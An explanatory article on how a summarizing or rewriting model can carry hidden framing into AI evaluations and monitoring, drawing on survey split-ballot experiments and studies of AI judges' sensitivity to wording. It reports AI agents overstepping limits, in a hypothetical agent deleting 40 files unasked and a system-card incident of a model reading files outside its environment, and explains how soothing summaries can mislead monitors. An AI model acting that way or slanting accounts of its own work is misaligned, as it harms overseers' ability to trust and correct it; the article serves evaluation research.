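# How a rewriting or summarizing model can carry framing into AI evaluations that look neutral

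## What a preprocessing model does in an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. A script can grade a multiple-choice exam against an answer key, but many current tests are more open-ended. An AI system that writes a research paper, or works on a company's software for days, produces a lot of text that somebody has to assess. Evaluators often give that job to another AI model, which follows written instructions and returns a label or a score. People in the field call this "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model.

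The judge often receives a version of the material that another model has summarized, paraphrased or put into a standard style, rather than the original. That model's word choices could slant the evaluation, because wording can affect the answers of both people and AI judges. This could happen even when the judge and its instructions look neutral.

### From source text to verdict

The *source text* is the material before any model alters it. A *rewriter*, or preprocessing model, summarizes, paraphrases or restyles the source text to produce the *rewritten text*. The *judge*, a model or a person, reads the rewritten text and gives a *verdict*, which is a label, a score or a choice between two candidates.

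Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself with software tools, reorganizes a company's code overnight. Its log, which is the source text, records that it deleted 40 files nobody had asked it to delete. The log is too long to read, so a rewriter condenses it to a page. The rewriter might write that the agent "cleaned up unused files" or that it "deleted files without permission". The judge gets that page and a question about the agent's conduct, and the judge's answer goes into the results.

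Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of chain in a controlled experiment, *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*. The judge graded how relevant a web document was to a search query, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). OpenAI's GPT-4o first condensed each document to about 80 or 120 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). GPT-4o and a smaller model then graded both the full documents and the summaries. On all three test collections, GPT-4o called more documents irrelevant when it read summaries. On the newest collection, the share rose from 21% to 26%. Human assessors, who had read the full documents, called 37% irrelevant. The summaries therefore moved GPT-4o closer to the human figure, so a shift in one direction is not necessarily a mistake. But nobody could have found the shift by reading the judge's prompt, which was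 the same for full documents and summaries.

### Why evaluators add the first model

The most obvious reason to use a preprocessing model is the length of the material. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single task can now produce 100 million to a billion tokens. Anthropic generated tens of thousands of transcripts for the alignment tests in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Its experts read hundreds by hand, and models helped review the rest of the evidence.

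Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, lets users summarize, search and group agent transcripts. In a typical workflow from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, one step describes a behaviour in each transcript, such as what the agent was looking for when it tried to open a file that does not exist. A later step sorts those descriptions by root cause, so any slant in their wording is part of the evidence it uses.

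Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describe a tool in *Transect* that condenses even further. They demonstrate it on a run of almost 13 million tokens in which an agent had to produce a machine learning paper. A model read each of the main agent's 580 outputs and gave it one label, such as "Debugging" or "Writing up". A human reviewer sees these labels as a coloured band on a timeline, so the labelling model is the rewriter and the human is the judge. Only two outputs were labelled "Hypothesising". Pilditch and colleagues point out that allowing one label per output may hide ideas that came up in passing, and a reviewer who saw only the labels could easily conclude that the agent had hardly any ideas. They warn that tools of this kind risk "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable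 claims", so they link every label to the passage it came from.

The same structure also appears outside the laboratory. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for abuse of a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer. Thousands of clicks on a website may be advertising fraud even though one click is harmless, so the monitor has to detect patterns across many sessions. A model first summarizes each session, which can run to several hundred thousand tokens, in a few hundred. A second pass combines hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report with a harm rating. By the time staff use the rating to decide which reports to read, the original sessions have been summarized twice.

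A judge costs less to run on an 80-token summary than on a whole document, although the rewriter still has to read the document once. The savings are therefore largest when the rewriter is cheaper than the judge or when many judgments reuse one summary.

Privacy can also be a reason for an intermediate step. The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* includes removing personal data among the steps an analyst may take before anyone inspects the transcripts. A language model can remove such data when names and circumstances appear throughout free text. Sumers and colleagues mention privacy as one reason not to have people read traffic that no classifier has flagged. They do not treat summaries as anonymous, however, and apply the same access rules to them as to the originals.

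Other evaluators want a uniform style, usually to hide who wrote what. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 79 researchers to score research ideas from human experts and from an AI system. Tone might have revealed the source of an idea, so a model first rewrote every idea in the same style. In a small check, expert readers who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. One author also compared each human proposal with its rewritten version to confirm that all the content had survived. That comparison checked only content, and a rewrite can keep all of a proposal's content while making it sound bolder or duller than the original.

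When the judge is a model, evaluators have a further reason to hide authorship, because such judges tend to favour their own text, a bias called self-preference. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had a third model pick two words in the judge's own answer, then replaced them with synonyms. The judge then favoured its own wrong answers less often. But when they tried a more thorough disguise, having the judge paraphrase the rival answer so that both would sound alike, self-preference increased.

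Finally, evaluators use rewriters to make fresh test items. Models may have seen public exam questions during training, so a high score can reflect memory. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) had two small models paraphrase science questions and then answer both versions. Accuracy fell on the paraphrases, which he interprets as a sign of memorized or brittle knowledge. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) applies the method to 53,966 questions, too many to paraphrase by hand. In both studies, the tested model reads the rewritten text and its answers are scored against an answer key. Evaluators can still mistake an effect of the rewriting for a fact about the tested model. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that rewording moves results in both directions, which memory alone cannot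 explain, and concludes that some apparent signs of memorization are sensitivity to wording.

A rewriting model can do more to shape new test items than paraphrase them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests whether models can judge AI safety research, started from 93 proposals by human researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that could have prompted each proposal, and the team used these questions, along with some of its own, to generate new proposals. The team found some evidence that when AI judges compare two proposals that come from the same question, they give too much weight to how well each one answers it. If so, the wording of the question would affect the verdict, and Claude supplied much of that wording.

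### Two kinds of framing

*Framing* is wording, emphasis or order that affects judgment independently of the facts a text states. There are two kinds, which need different remedies.

*Equivalence framing* uses two logically equivalent wordings, such as "90% of patients survive" and "10% of patients die", or "the model passed 45 of the 50 tests" and "the model failed 5 of the 50 tests". A judge that approves of one wording and disapproves of the other has contradicted itself, and the error is in how it reads them.

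*Emphasis framing* changes which true facts a description includes or stresses. "The agent finished the job two hours early" and "the agent finished the job after ignoring two warnings" may both be true of the same job. A judge that responds differently to these sentences may be reasoning well, because they give it different information. Someone has to restore the omitted facts, since a more consistent judge would still lack them.

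Anthropic's system card illustrates the difference between emphasis and accuracy. Anthropic asked its model Claude Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the card's alignment chapter with internal discussions. The review found the draft accurate and stated that its reservations "concern selection rather than accuracy". For example, the draft described one incident in which a model had read files outside its permitted environment, but covered two related observations only in aggregate. Anthropic agreed with the review's broad conclusions and replied that it needed third parties' approval to describe those two. A fact-checker could have confirmed every sentence of the draft without noticing this uneven coverage.

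Every summary emphasizes some things over others, because a summarizer has to leave things out. Mohtadi and colleagues gave their summarizer a strict prompt that forbids opinions and requires names, dates and numbers exactly as written. But the prompt also includes the instruction "Focus on the main ideas and essential information", which leaves the model to choose what is essential.

The two summaries of the 40 deletions combine emphasis framing and equivalence framing. If nothing in the project used the files and no standing instruction allowed the agent to remove them, both summaries are true. One mentions that the files were unused but omits the lack of permission, and the other does the reverse, which is emphasis framing. The choice between "cleaned up" and "deleted" is closer to equivalence framing, because both verbs describe the same operation.

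### Laundered framing and its three conditions

*Laundered framing* is framing that a rewriter adds and that affects the verdict without appearing in the judge's prompt or the published record of the evaluation. It can occur only if the rewriter makes a *directional shift* (a change that goes mostly one way across many items), the judge responds to that shift, and the checks on the evaluation cover only the judge.

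A hypothetical example shows how the first two conditions combine. Suppose a judge condemns 30% of file deletions when the summary describes them mildly and 70% when it describes them harshly, and the choice of wording is unrelated to how bad a deletion was. If a rewriter uses the mild wording half the time, the judge condemns 50% of deletions. If another rewriter uses it 90% of the time, the judge condemns 34% (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 70). The 16-point gap equals the difference in how often the rewriters use mild wording (0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4) multiplied by the effect of wording on the judge (40 points). If either factor is zero, the gap disappears. A judge that ignores wording will condemn the same share of deletions however slanted the rewriter is. When the judge does respond to wording, two equally slanted rewriters can still shift its verdicts, but they won't distort a comparison of their results.

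Researchers can test how an AI judge responds to framing by deliberately rewriting the text it scores. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) used a model to make research ideas sound more certain, more visionary or more novel while keeping their scientific substance, so that any change in the judge's score comes from presentation.

The third condition concerns where people look for bias. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compares nine ways to reduce bias in AI judges, including asking twice with the candidates in reverse order, taking a majority of three answers, and requiring a scoring rubric or step-by-step reasoning. Some work well, and the best combination raised one judge's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points. But all nine change how the judge receives its instructions or how its answers are counted. None of them goes back to an earlier version of the text, so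 a judge asked three times about a text that says "cleaned up unused files" reads the same phrase each time.

Random variation is a different problem from a directional shift. If a rewriter calls a deletion a clean-up on one run and a violation on the next, single verdicts become unreliable, but the errors do not consistently favor one side, and an evaluator who runs the rewriter again will notice the disagreement. Repeated runs do not expose a directional shift, because it appears in all of them. Pilditch and colleagues ran their labelling model five times on every output and got unanimous research-activity labels for 82% of them. They note that this stability does not show the labels are right. A model with a consistent slant would look just as stable.

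Laundered framing differs from factual error. If a summary reports 4 deleted files and the log has 40, anyone can show the error by comparing the two. Anthropic's staff made such comparisons for their monitoring system and rated 96% of the session summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. The completeness rating might catch a summary that left out the missing permission, if the rater thought that detail important, but neither rating measures whether the wording is slanted. In the later human review, staff went back to the original prompts when a user report suggested a violation, so they would check an alarming summary against its source but might not check a soothing one. Anthropic withholds the summarizer's instructions to make attacks on the system harder, which is a sensible precaution but means outsiders cannot examine them.

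A judge model can be biased even when no rewriter is involved. Soumik measures such biases with pairs of answers that deserve a tie, such as the same content in plain prose and with headings and bullet points, so any consistent preference comes from the judge. Laundered framing uses these preferences, but the rewriter determines which items benefit from them. If the judge prefers headings and bullet points, a rewriter that adds them mainly to one side's answers helps that side, while adding the same ones to every answer favours no one.

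An auditor checking the verdict on the 40 deletions would probably start with the judge's prompt. Suppose it reads: "Here is an account of an agent's work. Did the agent act outside its instructions? Answer yes or no, and explain." The question contains no loaded words, allows both answers, and is the same for every agent in the evaluation. The auditor might then read the judge's explanation that tidying up unused files is an ordinary part of reorganizing code. That is a reasonable inference from the summary the judge received, but given the other summary, the same judge would have answered yes with an equally good explanation. The deciding fact, that nobody had asked for the deletions, is in the log, which the auditor has not opened.

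## What split-ballot experiments show about question wording

Framing hidden in a neutral-looking rewrite or summary can sway a judge only if the judge's verdicts change with wording. Survey researchers have measured this sensitivity in people since the 1940s. Their standard method is the *split-ballot experiment*, in which random halves of a sample answer differently worded versions of the same question.

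### How the design works

A split-ballot experiment tests whether one word in a question matters by randomly giving each respondent one of two versions. Frankovic explains in *Forbid Or Allow?* that an interviewer can flip a coin or alternate the versions, and that a computer can now make the assignment. Asking everyone both versions could hide the word's effect, because people may remember their first answer and try to stay consistent with it. Comparing this year's poll with last year's doesn't isolate the effect either, because opinion may have changed in the meantime.

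The people in the two halves of the sample differ only by chance in age, income, party and everything else that could affect their answers, and such differences tend to shrink as the sample grows. If the gap in answers is larger than chance would normally produce, the researcher can attribute it to the changed phrase. Pew Research Center's *'Good jobs' vs. 'jobs'* gives an example from 2019. In one half, 60% said that plenty of "jobs" were available in their area, while in the other, 48% said the same of "good jobs".

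This reasoning holds only if nothing else changes along with the phrase. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes an experiment in which 34% of respondents said driving standards had fallen, compared with 27% when a question about younger drivers came first. A researcher who reworded a question and also moved it within the questionnaire couldn't tell which change had affected the answers.

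### "Forbid" and "allow"

Donald Rugg published the most famous of these experiments in 1941. He asked one group, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" and another whether the United States should forbid them. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports that 75% of respondents would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them, although the two answers seem to mean the same thing. Rugg's explanation, quoted in a Macmillan textbook, was that the word "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent.

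Interest in such experiments faded after the 1940s. Schuman and Presser, who revived the research, thought one reason was that many of the earlier questions were too idiosyncratic to teach a general lesson (*Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, 1977). They repeated Rugg's experiment in the 1970s and again found more people willing to "not allow" than to "forbid".

*Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects* (Krosnick and Schuman, 1988) reports two later repeats of Rugg's experiment. In December 1983, 37% of respondents would not allow the speeches and 19% would forbid them. Americans had become much more tolerant of such speeches since Rugg's time, but the gap between the two wordings had hardly changed, from 21 points to about 19. In April 1984, with a five-point answer scale, the gap was about 11 points.

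One explanation, from Hippler and Schwarz's *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing* (1986), is that people who don't care either way say no to either question, since they want neither a ban nor official permission. Rugg's figures would then mean that 54% wanted to forbid the speeches, 25% wanted to allow them, and the remaining 21% would have said no to whichever question they got.

Krosnick and Schuman found little evidence that the gap is smaller among people with firm views, as it should be if this explanation were complete. In 1983 the gap was 17 points among people who said they were very certain of their opinion and 19 points among people who found the issue difficult. In 1984 it was 22 points among people with strong feelings and practically zero among the rest, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Across 27 experiments on wording, order and format, they made 31 comparisons between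 people with stronger and weaker attitudes, and the weaker group showed the larger effect in 15 and the smaller effect in 16. The main exception was that people with weaker attitudes were more likely to pick a middle option when the question offered one. Strong opinions therefore seem to give people little general protection against wording effects.

The size of the effect is hard to predict. In 1989 the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asked about marriages between Black and white people. Frankovic reports that 19% said yes when asked if the law should forbid them, while 32% said no when asked if it should allow them. For a speech by an admitted communist, the figures were 34% and 35%. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) summarizes a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, that found a large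 average effect for "forbid" and "allow", but the results varied so much that some studies found the reverse.

Rugg's respondents leaned towards no, but some people apparently tend to agree with whatever statement they hear. Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment in which Schuman and Presser asked people to agree or disagree with one of two opposite statements about crime. About 60% agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions, but only 43% disagreed when the statement blamed social conditions more than individuals.

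Many wording changes make almost no difference. Asking "Would you favor or oppose" a gun law produces nearly the same answers as asking "Would you favor" it. Frankovic, who directed surveys at CBS News, says double-digit wording effects are the exception. Researchers usually have to run the experiment to find out whether a phrase matters.

### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

One of the largest effects comes from questions about government spending. In 1984 the General Social Survey asked whether the country was spending too little on various problems, using three versions of the list. The share of respondents who said too little was 69.3% for "caring for the poor", 64.0% for "assistance to the poor", and 24.6% for "welfare". *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (Smith, 1987) analyzes these results and a repeat from 1985, in which 64.7% of 762 respondents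 said the country spent too little on assistance to the poor and 19.3% of 719 said so of welfare.

The difference is 45.4 percentage points. To see how much of it could be chance, one first calculates the standard error, which measures how far such a difference typically varies from sample to sample:

√(0.647 × 0.353 / 762 + 0.193 × 0.807 / 719) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.5 points, to either side, so it runs from about 41 to 50. The formula is for a simple random sample, but the General Social Survey draws its interviews in clusters, which usually makes estimates less precise. Even if clustering doubled the variance, the interval would only widen to about 39 to 52, so chance can't explain a gap of this size.

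Smith also compared surveys by other organizations going back to 1968. Support for spending more on the poor exceeded support for spending more on welfare by an average of 39 points. Support for helping the unemployed was on average 12 points higher than for welfare, while support for food stamps was no higher than for welfare. On a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees, respondents also rated people on welfare about 20 degrees lower than poor people.

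Smith then tested two explanations. One, proposed by an earlier researcher, was that "welfare" was a code word for race. If so, answers about welfare should be more closely related to racial attitudes than answers about the poor. Smith checked this against 20 questions on race, using gamma, a measure of association that runs from −1 to 1. The 1985 averages were nearly the same, 0.254 for welfare and 0.246 for the poor, and he concluded that race did not explain the gap. The test is less decisive than he suggests, because gamma measures how closely support for spending is related to racial attitudes, not how many people support it. If the word "welfare" brought racial stereotypes to mind and lowered support by a similar amount among respondents whatever their racial attitudes, the two averages could still be equal.

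Smith's preferred explanation was that "welfare" makes people think of waste, cheating and bureaucracy. His evidence was indirect, because the surveys had no question about government waste. People who opposed more spending on welfare tended to say that their taxes were too high, while people who opposed more spending on the poor were slightly *less* likely to say so. Many people who felt alienated from society had low incomes and might benefit from the programs. Alienated people were more likely than others to want more spending on the poor, but this tendency was weaker or even reversed for welfare. Smith thought some of them saw welfare as waste rather than as a benefit. This fits the data, but nobody had asked the respondents what either term brought to mind.

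### When the versions also differ in content

"Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" are close in meaning, but many widely quoted examples of wording effects compare questions that differ more. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* cites a January 2003 survey in which 68% of Americans favored military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. Support was 43% when the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Only the longer question mentions casualties, so this is emphasis framing. Someone who would accept a war with few casualties but not one with thousands could consistently answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

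In another example from the same guide, the two questions differ less in content and describe much the same act. In 2005, 51% of respondents favored letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", while 44% favored letting doctors assist such patients "in committing suicide", a gap of only 7 points.

In March 2026, Morris (2026), in *How you word a poll question can have a large impact*, surveyed 1,035 American adults about immigration, using questions that differed in a loaded word and in several points of substance. An "amnesty program" that would give legal status to people who had entered the country illegally had 45% support, with 47% opposed. A "path to citizenship" for undocumented immigrants had 76% support, with 18% opposed. Morris describes this as a 60-point swing "driven entirely by question wording". The 60 points are the change in the margin, from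 2 points against to 58 points in favor. Support differed by 31 points.

But the "path to citizenship" question covered only immigrants who had been in the country for at least ten years, paid their taxes and cleared a background check. The "amnesty" question had no such conditions. A respondent who wanted legal status only for people who met those conditions would oppose the amnesty and support the path to citizenship, even after reading both questions carefully. The poll also wasn't a clean split ballot, since a respondent could get two versions of the question, separated by unrelated items. To isolate the effect of the word "amnesty", a pollster would have to attach the same three conditions and the same legal status to both versions, then randomly assign each respondent one of them.

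Random assignment shows that something in the changed text made a difference, but not which of these two kinds of effect it was. In another Pew experiment, respondents read about an election with a million voters in which some people had voted while ineligible. When one person had done so, 41% called it a major problem, and when 10,000 had, 69% did. That difference isn't a bias, because the two texts describe problems of different sizes. To tell the two kinds of effect apart, the researcher has to compare the texts and decide whether a reasonable person could answer them differently.

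### Whether any wording is neutral

One obvious reading of Smith's results is that "assistance to the poor" is the plain description and "welfare" is the loaded one, and Smith leans toward this reading. He calls "poor" the more valid measure of support for the welfare state because answers to questions using that word were more closely related to people's views on redistribution and government help. The items about the poor had the stronger association in 18 of 21 comparisons with political and social attitudes.

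That makes "poor" the better word for measuring whether Americans care about poverty, since a researcher studying that should try to keep out thoughts of waste and bureaucracy. Whether those thoughts are a distortion depends on what the survey is for. A politician who wants to know how voters would react to a larger welfare budget has reason to leave them in, because voters will probably think about waste when they hear of the budget. Smith warns against relying on either term alone. Someone who saw only the welfare figure might conclude that the public was callous, while administrators who saw only the figure for the poor might imagine strong support for their programs.

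There may therefore be no neutral wording. A question has to call its subject something, and each name brings slightly different things to mind. Researchers can sometimes check answers to factual questions against an outside record, such as a pay slip, but Kalton and Schuman point out that opinions have no such record. Researchers can check, as Smith did, whether the answers are related to other attitudes in the way a theory predicts, but if they aren't, the theory may be at fault rather than the question. *Forbid* and *allow* present the same difficulty. In *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006), Holleman concluded that both questions measure the underlying attitude equally well, and that the verb changes how people translate the same attitude into yes or no.

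Some wordings are still worse than others. Smith imagines a scale of descriptions from "loafers and bums" to "widows and orphans", with "welfare" towards the hostile end and "poor" towards the sympathetic end. A pollster can reject both extremes without finding a neutral wording between them.

Randomizing a question's wording shows a pollster how much the answers depend on it. It is useful to know that a result could be anywhere from 19% to 65%, but the pollster still needs the neutral wording to know which figure to report. Kalton and Schuman note that split-ballot research in general tests whether answers are consistent, so it usually can't identify the best form of a question.

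Averaging the versions doesn't solve the problem either, because the result depends on how many sympathetic phrases the researcher includes. In 1984, the share of Americans who wanted more spending averaged 44% across "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", weighted equally. Adding "caring for the poor" raises the average to 53%, a majority.

### What carries over to an AI judge

The method works at least as well on an AI judge as on people. Survey researchers need two groups because respondents remember the first question. An evaluator can give the same model both versions of a text in separate sessions, so that neither answer affects the other, and see which individual verdicts change. Smith's experiment could measure only the net difference between two groups, so it would have missed any respondents who were more generous towards "welfare" than towards "the poor". Evaluators can also adapt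 Schuman and Presser's reversed statements by giving a judge two questions worded in opposite directions.

The limits of the method also apply to AI evaluations. If a judge is harsher on an agent that "deleted files" than on one that "cleaned up files", the evaluator learns that the verb affects the verdict, but not which verb to use. The source text can settle this for some factual questions. For example, the log shows whether anyone had asked the agent to delete the 40 files, so the evaluator can check which wording led the judge to the correct verdict. Whether the agent was careless is closer to an opinion question, and there the evaluator, much like Smith, can show that the wording matters but not which wording is right.

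The survey percentages don't apply to AI judges. The 64.7% in Smith's study is a share of people in a sample that represents American adults. If an AI judge condemns 64.7% of file deletions, that is a share of items, all judged by one model. More items or more runs make the estimate for that model more precise, but they provide little evidence about other models. The explanations may not apply either. A model that has learned from human writing could have picked up people's associations with "welfare" or "forbid", but only testing that model can establish whether the wording changes its verdicts, and in which direction. Even among people, the effect of "forbid" and "allow" sometimes reverses.

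Survey analysts often deal with wording effects by comparing groups instead of reporting totals. If everyone answers the same question, any slant should affect all groups about equally and cancel out. Kalton and Schuman say this assumption is often reasonable but not always safe, and it fails in Smith's tax result. An analyst comparing people who felt overtaxed with everyone else would have reached opposite conclusions depending on whether the survey said "welfare" or "the poor". An evaluator who compares two AI agents after sending both logs through the same rewriter makes the same assumption.

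Pew publishes the exact wording of its questions, so a skeptical reader can find the word "welfare" and object to it. Readers of an AI evaluation may not be able to do this with a rewriting model's loaded phrase, because the phrase is outside the question. It is as if a pollster published the question "Are we spending too little on this program?" but left out how the interviewer had described the program.

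## How far AI judges move when only the wording changes

In 2023 Tjuatja and colleagues reworded survey questions to test whether language models respond to the changes as people do. According to the summary in *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), the models did not show people's usual response biases, such as a tendency to agree, but their answers changed with some rewordings that make no difference to people.

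More recent models still respond to slanted wording. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compares the positions ten models took when the framing favored one side of an issue and when it favored the other. All ten moved towards the favored side, whichever of three AI judges scored their answers. However, these models were giving opinions, while a judge usually applies a criterion to a text, which makes contradictory verdicts easier to recognize as errors.

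### Asking for the opposite answer

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 14 AI judges with *paired prompts*, two versions of a judging question worded in opposite directions. For example, they asked whether a text was toxic and, separately, whether it was non-toxic. A judge that answers yes to one version should answer no to the other.

The judges assessed 1,000 texts for toxicity, 1,000 answers for truthfulness and 1,000 sentences for grammar. They also assessed 300 responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model help with something forbidden. For each item, the judge reasoned step by step, gave a one-sentence reason and answered yes or no.

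*Inconsistency* is the share of items on which the judge gives the same answer to both versions. *Acquiescence bias* is the share of yes answers across both versions, minus 50%. A consistent item always adds one yes and one no, so only inconsistent items can move this second measure:

acquiescence bias = (share answered yes twice − share answered no twice) / 2

One jailbreak item was about a video game that glorifies violence against civilians. GPT-5 answered yes when asked whether the response gave concrete, actionable guidance, because the response listed specific design elements. It also answered yes when asked whether the response avoided such guidance, because the description was only high-level. On another item, about stealing from a charity, GPT-5 answered no to both versions of the question. For these two items alone, inconsistency is 100%, but acquiescence bias is zero because two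 of the four answers are yes.

Average inconsistency across the four tasks ranged from 5.69% for GPT-5-mini to 66.29% for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta. Random guessing would give about 50%, so the Llama model was mostly repeating its answer as if the negation were not there. Chance explains little of GPT-5-mini's inconsistency, because its answers disagreed on only 0.8% of items when the team ran it three times on identical prompts. The team did not run this check on the other judges.

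Model families leaned in different directions. All four Llama judges leaned towards yes, by 0.2 to 2.4 points, and all four OpenAI judges leaned towards no, by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Alibaba's Qwen models were mixed, and one leaned towards no by 18 points.

The effect of wording on a published total is twice the acquiescence bias. GPT-5's bias was −1.38, so it found a property about 2.8 points less often when the question asked for the property than when it asked for the opposite. The corresponding gap in Rugg's "forbid" and "allow" experiment was 21 points, although his respondents were giving opinions and most of GPT-5's items had a correct answer. A small bias can also hide many inconsistent answers. Llama 3.2 1B's bias was only 0.19 points because the cases where it said yes to both a question and its opposite almost cancelled out the cases where it said no to both.

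Judges were least consistent when detecting jailbreaks, with an average inconsistency of 25.5%, though truthfulness was close behind at 25.1%. These averages mostly reflect the weakest judges. The difference is clearer among the four OpenAI judges, whose inconsistency was 9.8% for jailbreaks, 7.2% for truthfulness, 6.1% for grammar and 3.6% for toxicity. Jailbreak judgments may be less consistent partly because "concrete" and "actionable" are matters of degree, so a response with some detail can seem both to provide guidance and to avoid it.

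Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only negation, not other kinds of framing such as euphemism. The phrase "cleaned up files" in a summary, for example, frames an agent's actions without using negation. They also changed the judging question, whereas a rewriter leaves the question alone and changes the material, often by shifting its emphasis.

Negation also tests whether a judge can read a negative sentence, which many models still have trouble doing. *NegT2IBench* (2026) gave AI image judges requirements in plain and negated form. The answer should have flipped every time, but it flipped on 77.5% of items for one Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) and on 40.7% for an older one with 7 billion. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) asked 16 models whether they agreed with two statements, that someone "should" do something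 and that the person "should not". The two agreement rates should add up to 100%, but they added up to 92% for American models and only 46% for open-source ones, which agreed with both statements at similarly low rates.

### Rewording the question without reversing it

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) left negation out of *JudgeSense*. They had withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark, partly because one of its templates reversed the meaning of the answers and so inflated every judge's disagreement. In the new version, both wordings of a question call for the same answer, as in "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?"

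Each of 25 judges answered each wording twice, so the team could subtract a judge's disagreement between repeats of the same wording from its disagreement across wordings. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, but only two of the reductions met the team's threshold for practical importance. The largest reduction, roughly three times the next largest, came when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. The other three tasks asked for a yes-or-no answer or a choice between two texts.

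Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found larger effects with five wordings of each judging prompt. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all verdicts match and 0 when they match no more often than by chance. Kappa was 0.89 across five runs of an identical prompt. Across the five wordings, it averaged 0.40 in the results listed by judge and task, although the paper's text gives 0.24. Human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. People who compared the wordings rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100, so some of the judges' disagreement could reflect real differences in the instructions.

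Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, compared two prompt templates on ten questions. Two small OpenAI judges chose the better of two answers 20 times under each template. The majority choice changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question, or 25%. If those 20 cases were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 49%, but the actual uncertainty is larger because the two judges are related and saw the same ten questions. In the main experiment, an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority even when the prompt stayed the same, so some majorities might have changed without any rewording. One template also added step-by-step instructions, so the templates differed in more than wording. The result shows that a template can matter but gives only a rough idea of how often.

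Repeat runs matter a lot for interpreting these changes, because a judge can give different verdicts even when the wording stays the same. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts. Rerunning the judge changed the outcome on 21.2% of them. When Yorke described the task as coding assistance, 23.3% of outcomes differed from the original, only 3.8 points more than the average change from rerunning each setup. With new criteria that put accuracy first, the share that changed was 6.7 points higher than with reruns, but the overall score moved by only half a point because the changes went both ways. Someone using single verdicts for a safety review would still have reason to doubt them.

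### Wording that suggests an answer

A rewriter is more likely to shift a judge's answers in one direction if its text points towards a particular one. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested this with fixed cases from law, medicine and finance, and some simulated robot tasks. In one case, a person wants to sue a chain store whose local branch has closed, and the model must choose the legal category. The correct answer is "courts", but "consumer" is tempting.

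Some versions of the question named a category. Others didn't, but asked for an answer based on a selected detail, such as the customer's dissatisfaction with the store. Selecting a detail is similar to a rewriter's emphasis because both highlight part of the evidence.

The team tested nine open models on multiple-choice questions. Depending on the model, accuracy was 6 to 60 percentage points higher when the question named the right option than when it named a wrong one. It was only 3 to 8 points higher when the question pointed to a detail favoring the right option rather than a wrong one. Even with misleading details, accuracy was higher (67% to 85%) than with a neutral question (55% to 62%), perhaps because pointing to any part of the case helped. Comparing helpful with misleading details is therefore a better measure of slant than comparing either with the neutral question.

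These models could still read the whole case, so emphasis could have more effect on a judge that receives only a summary. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, which probably made them easier to sway.

Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, measured the direction of errors with 300 arithmetic problems about two people. The model had to say whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first person's. Some prompts included "more", "less" or "equal" in a question or a background sentence. The *directional error* for an answer is the share of problems on which the model gives that answer, out of all the problems for which that answer is wrong.

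Across the six models tested, a cue word in the prompt usually made models more likely to give that word as their answer. The cue "equal" raised the rate of wrong "equal" answers from almost nothing to as much as 94%. In one exception, a hint towards "less" made Claude Sonnet 3.7 answer "more" more often. On the 213 problems where "more" was wrong, it gave that answer 26% of the time with a neutral prompt and 51% of the time when a sentence at the start hinted at "less".

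That reversal may have happened because Sonnet followed the meaning of the hint rather than the word. The hints described the first person, while the answer had to describe the second, and if the first person usually spends less, the second spends more. Shafiei and colleagues noticed a similar mix-up when models had to give their reasoning in a fixed format. The models often calculated correctly but described the wrong person, so not every directional error is a reasoning error. Free-form reasoning brought most error rates below 30%, although the cue words still had some influence.

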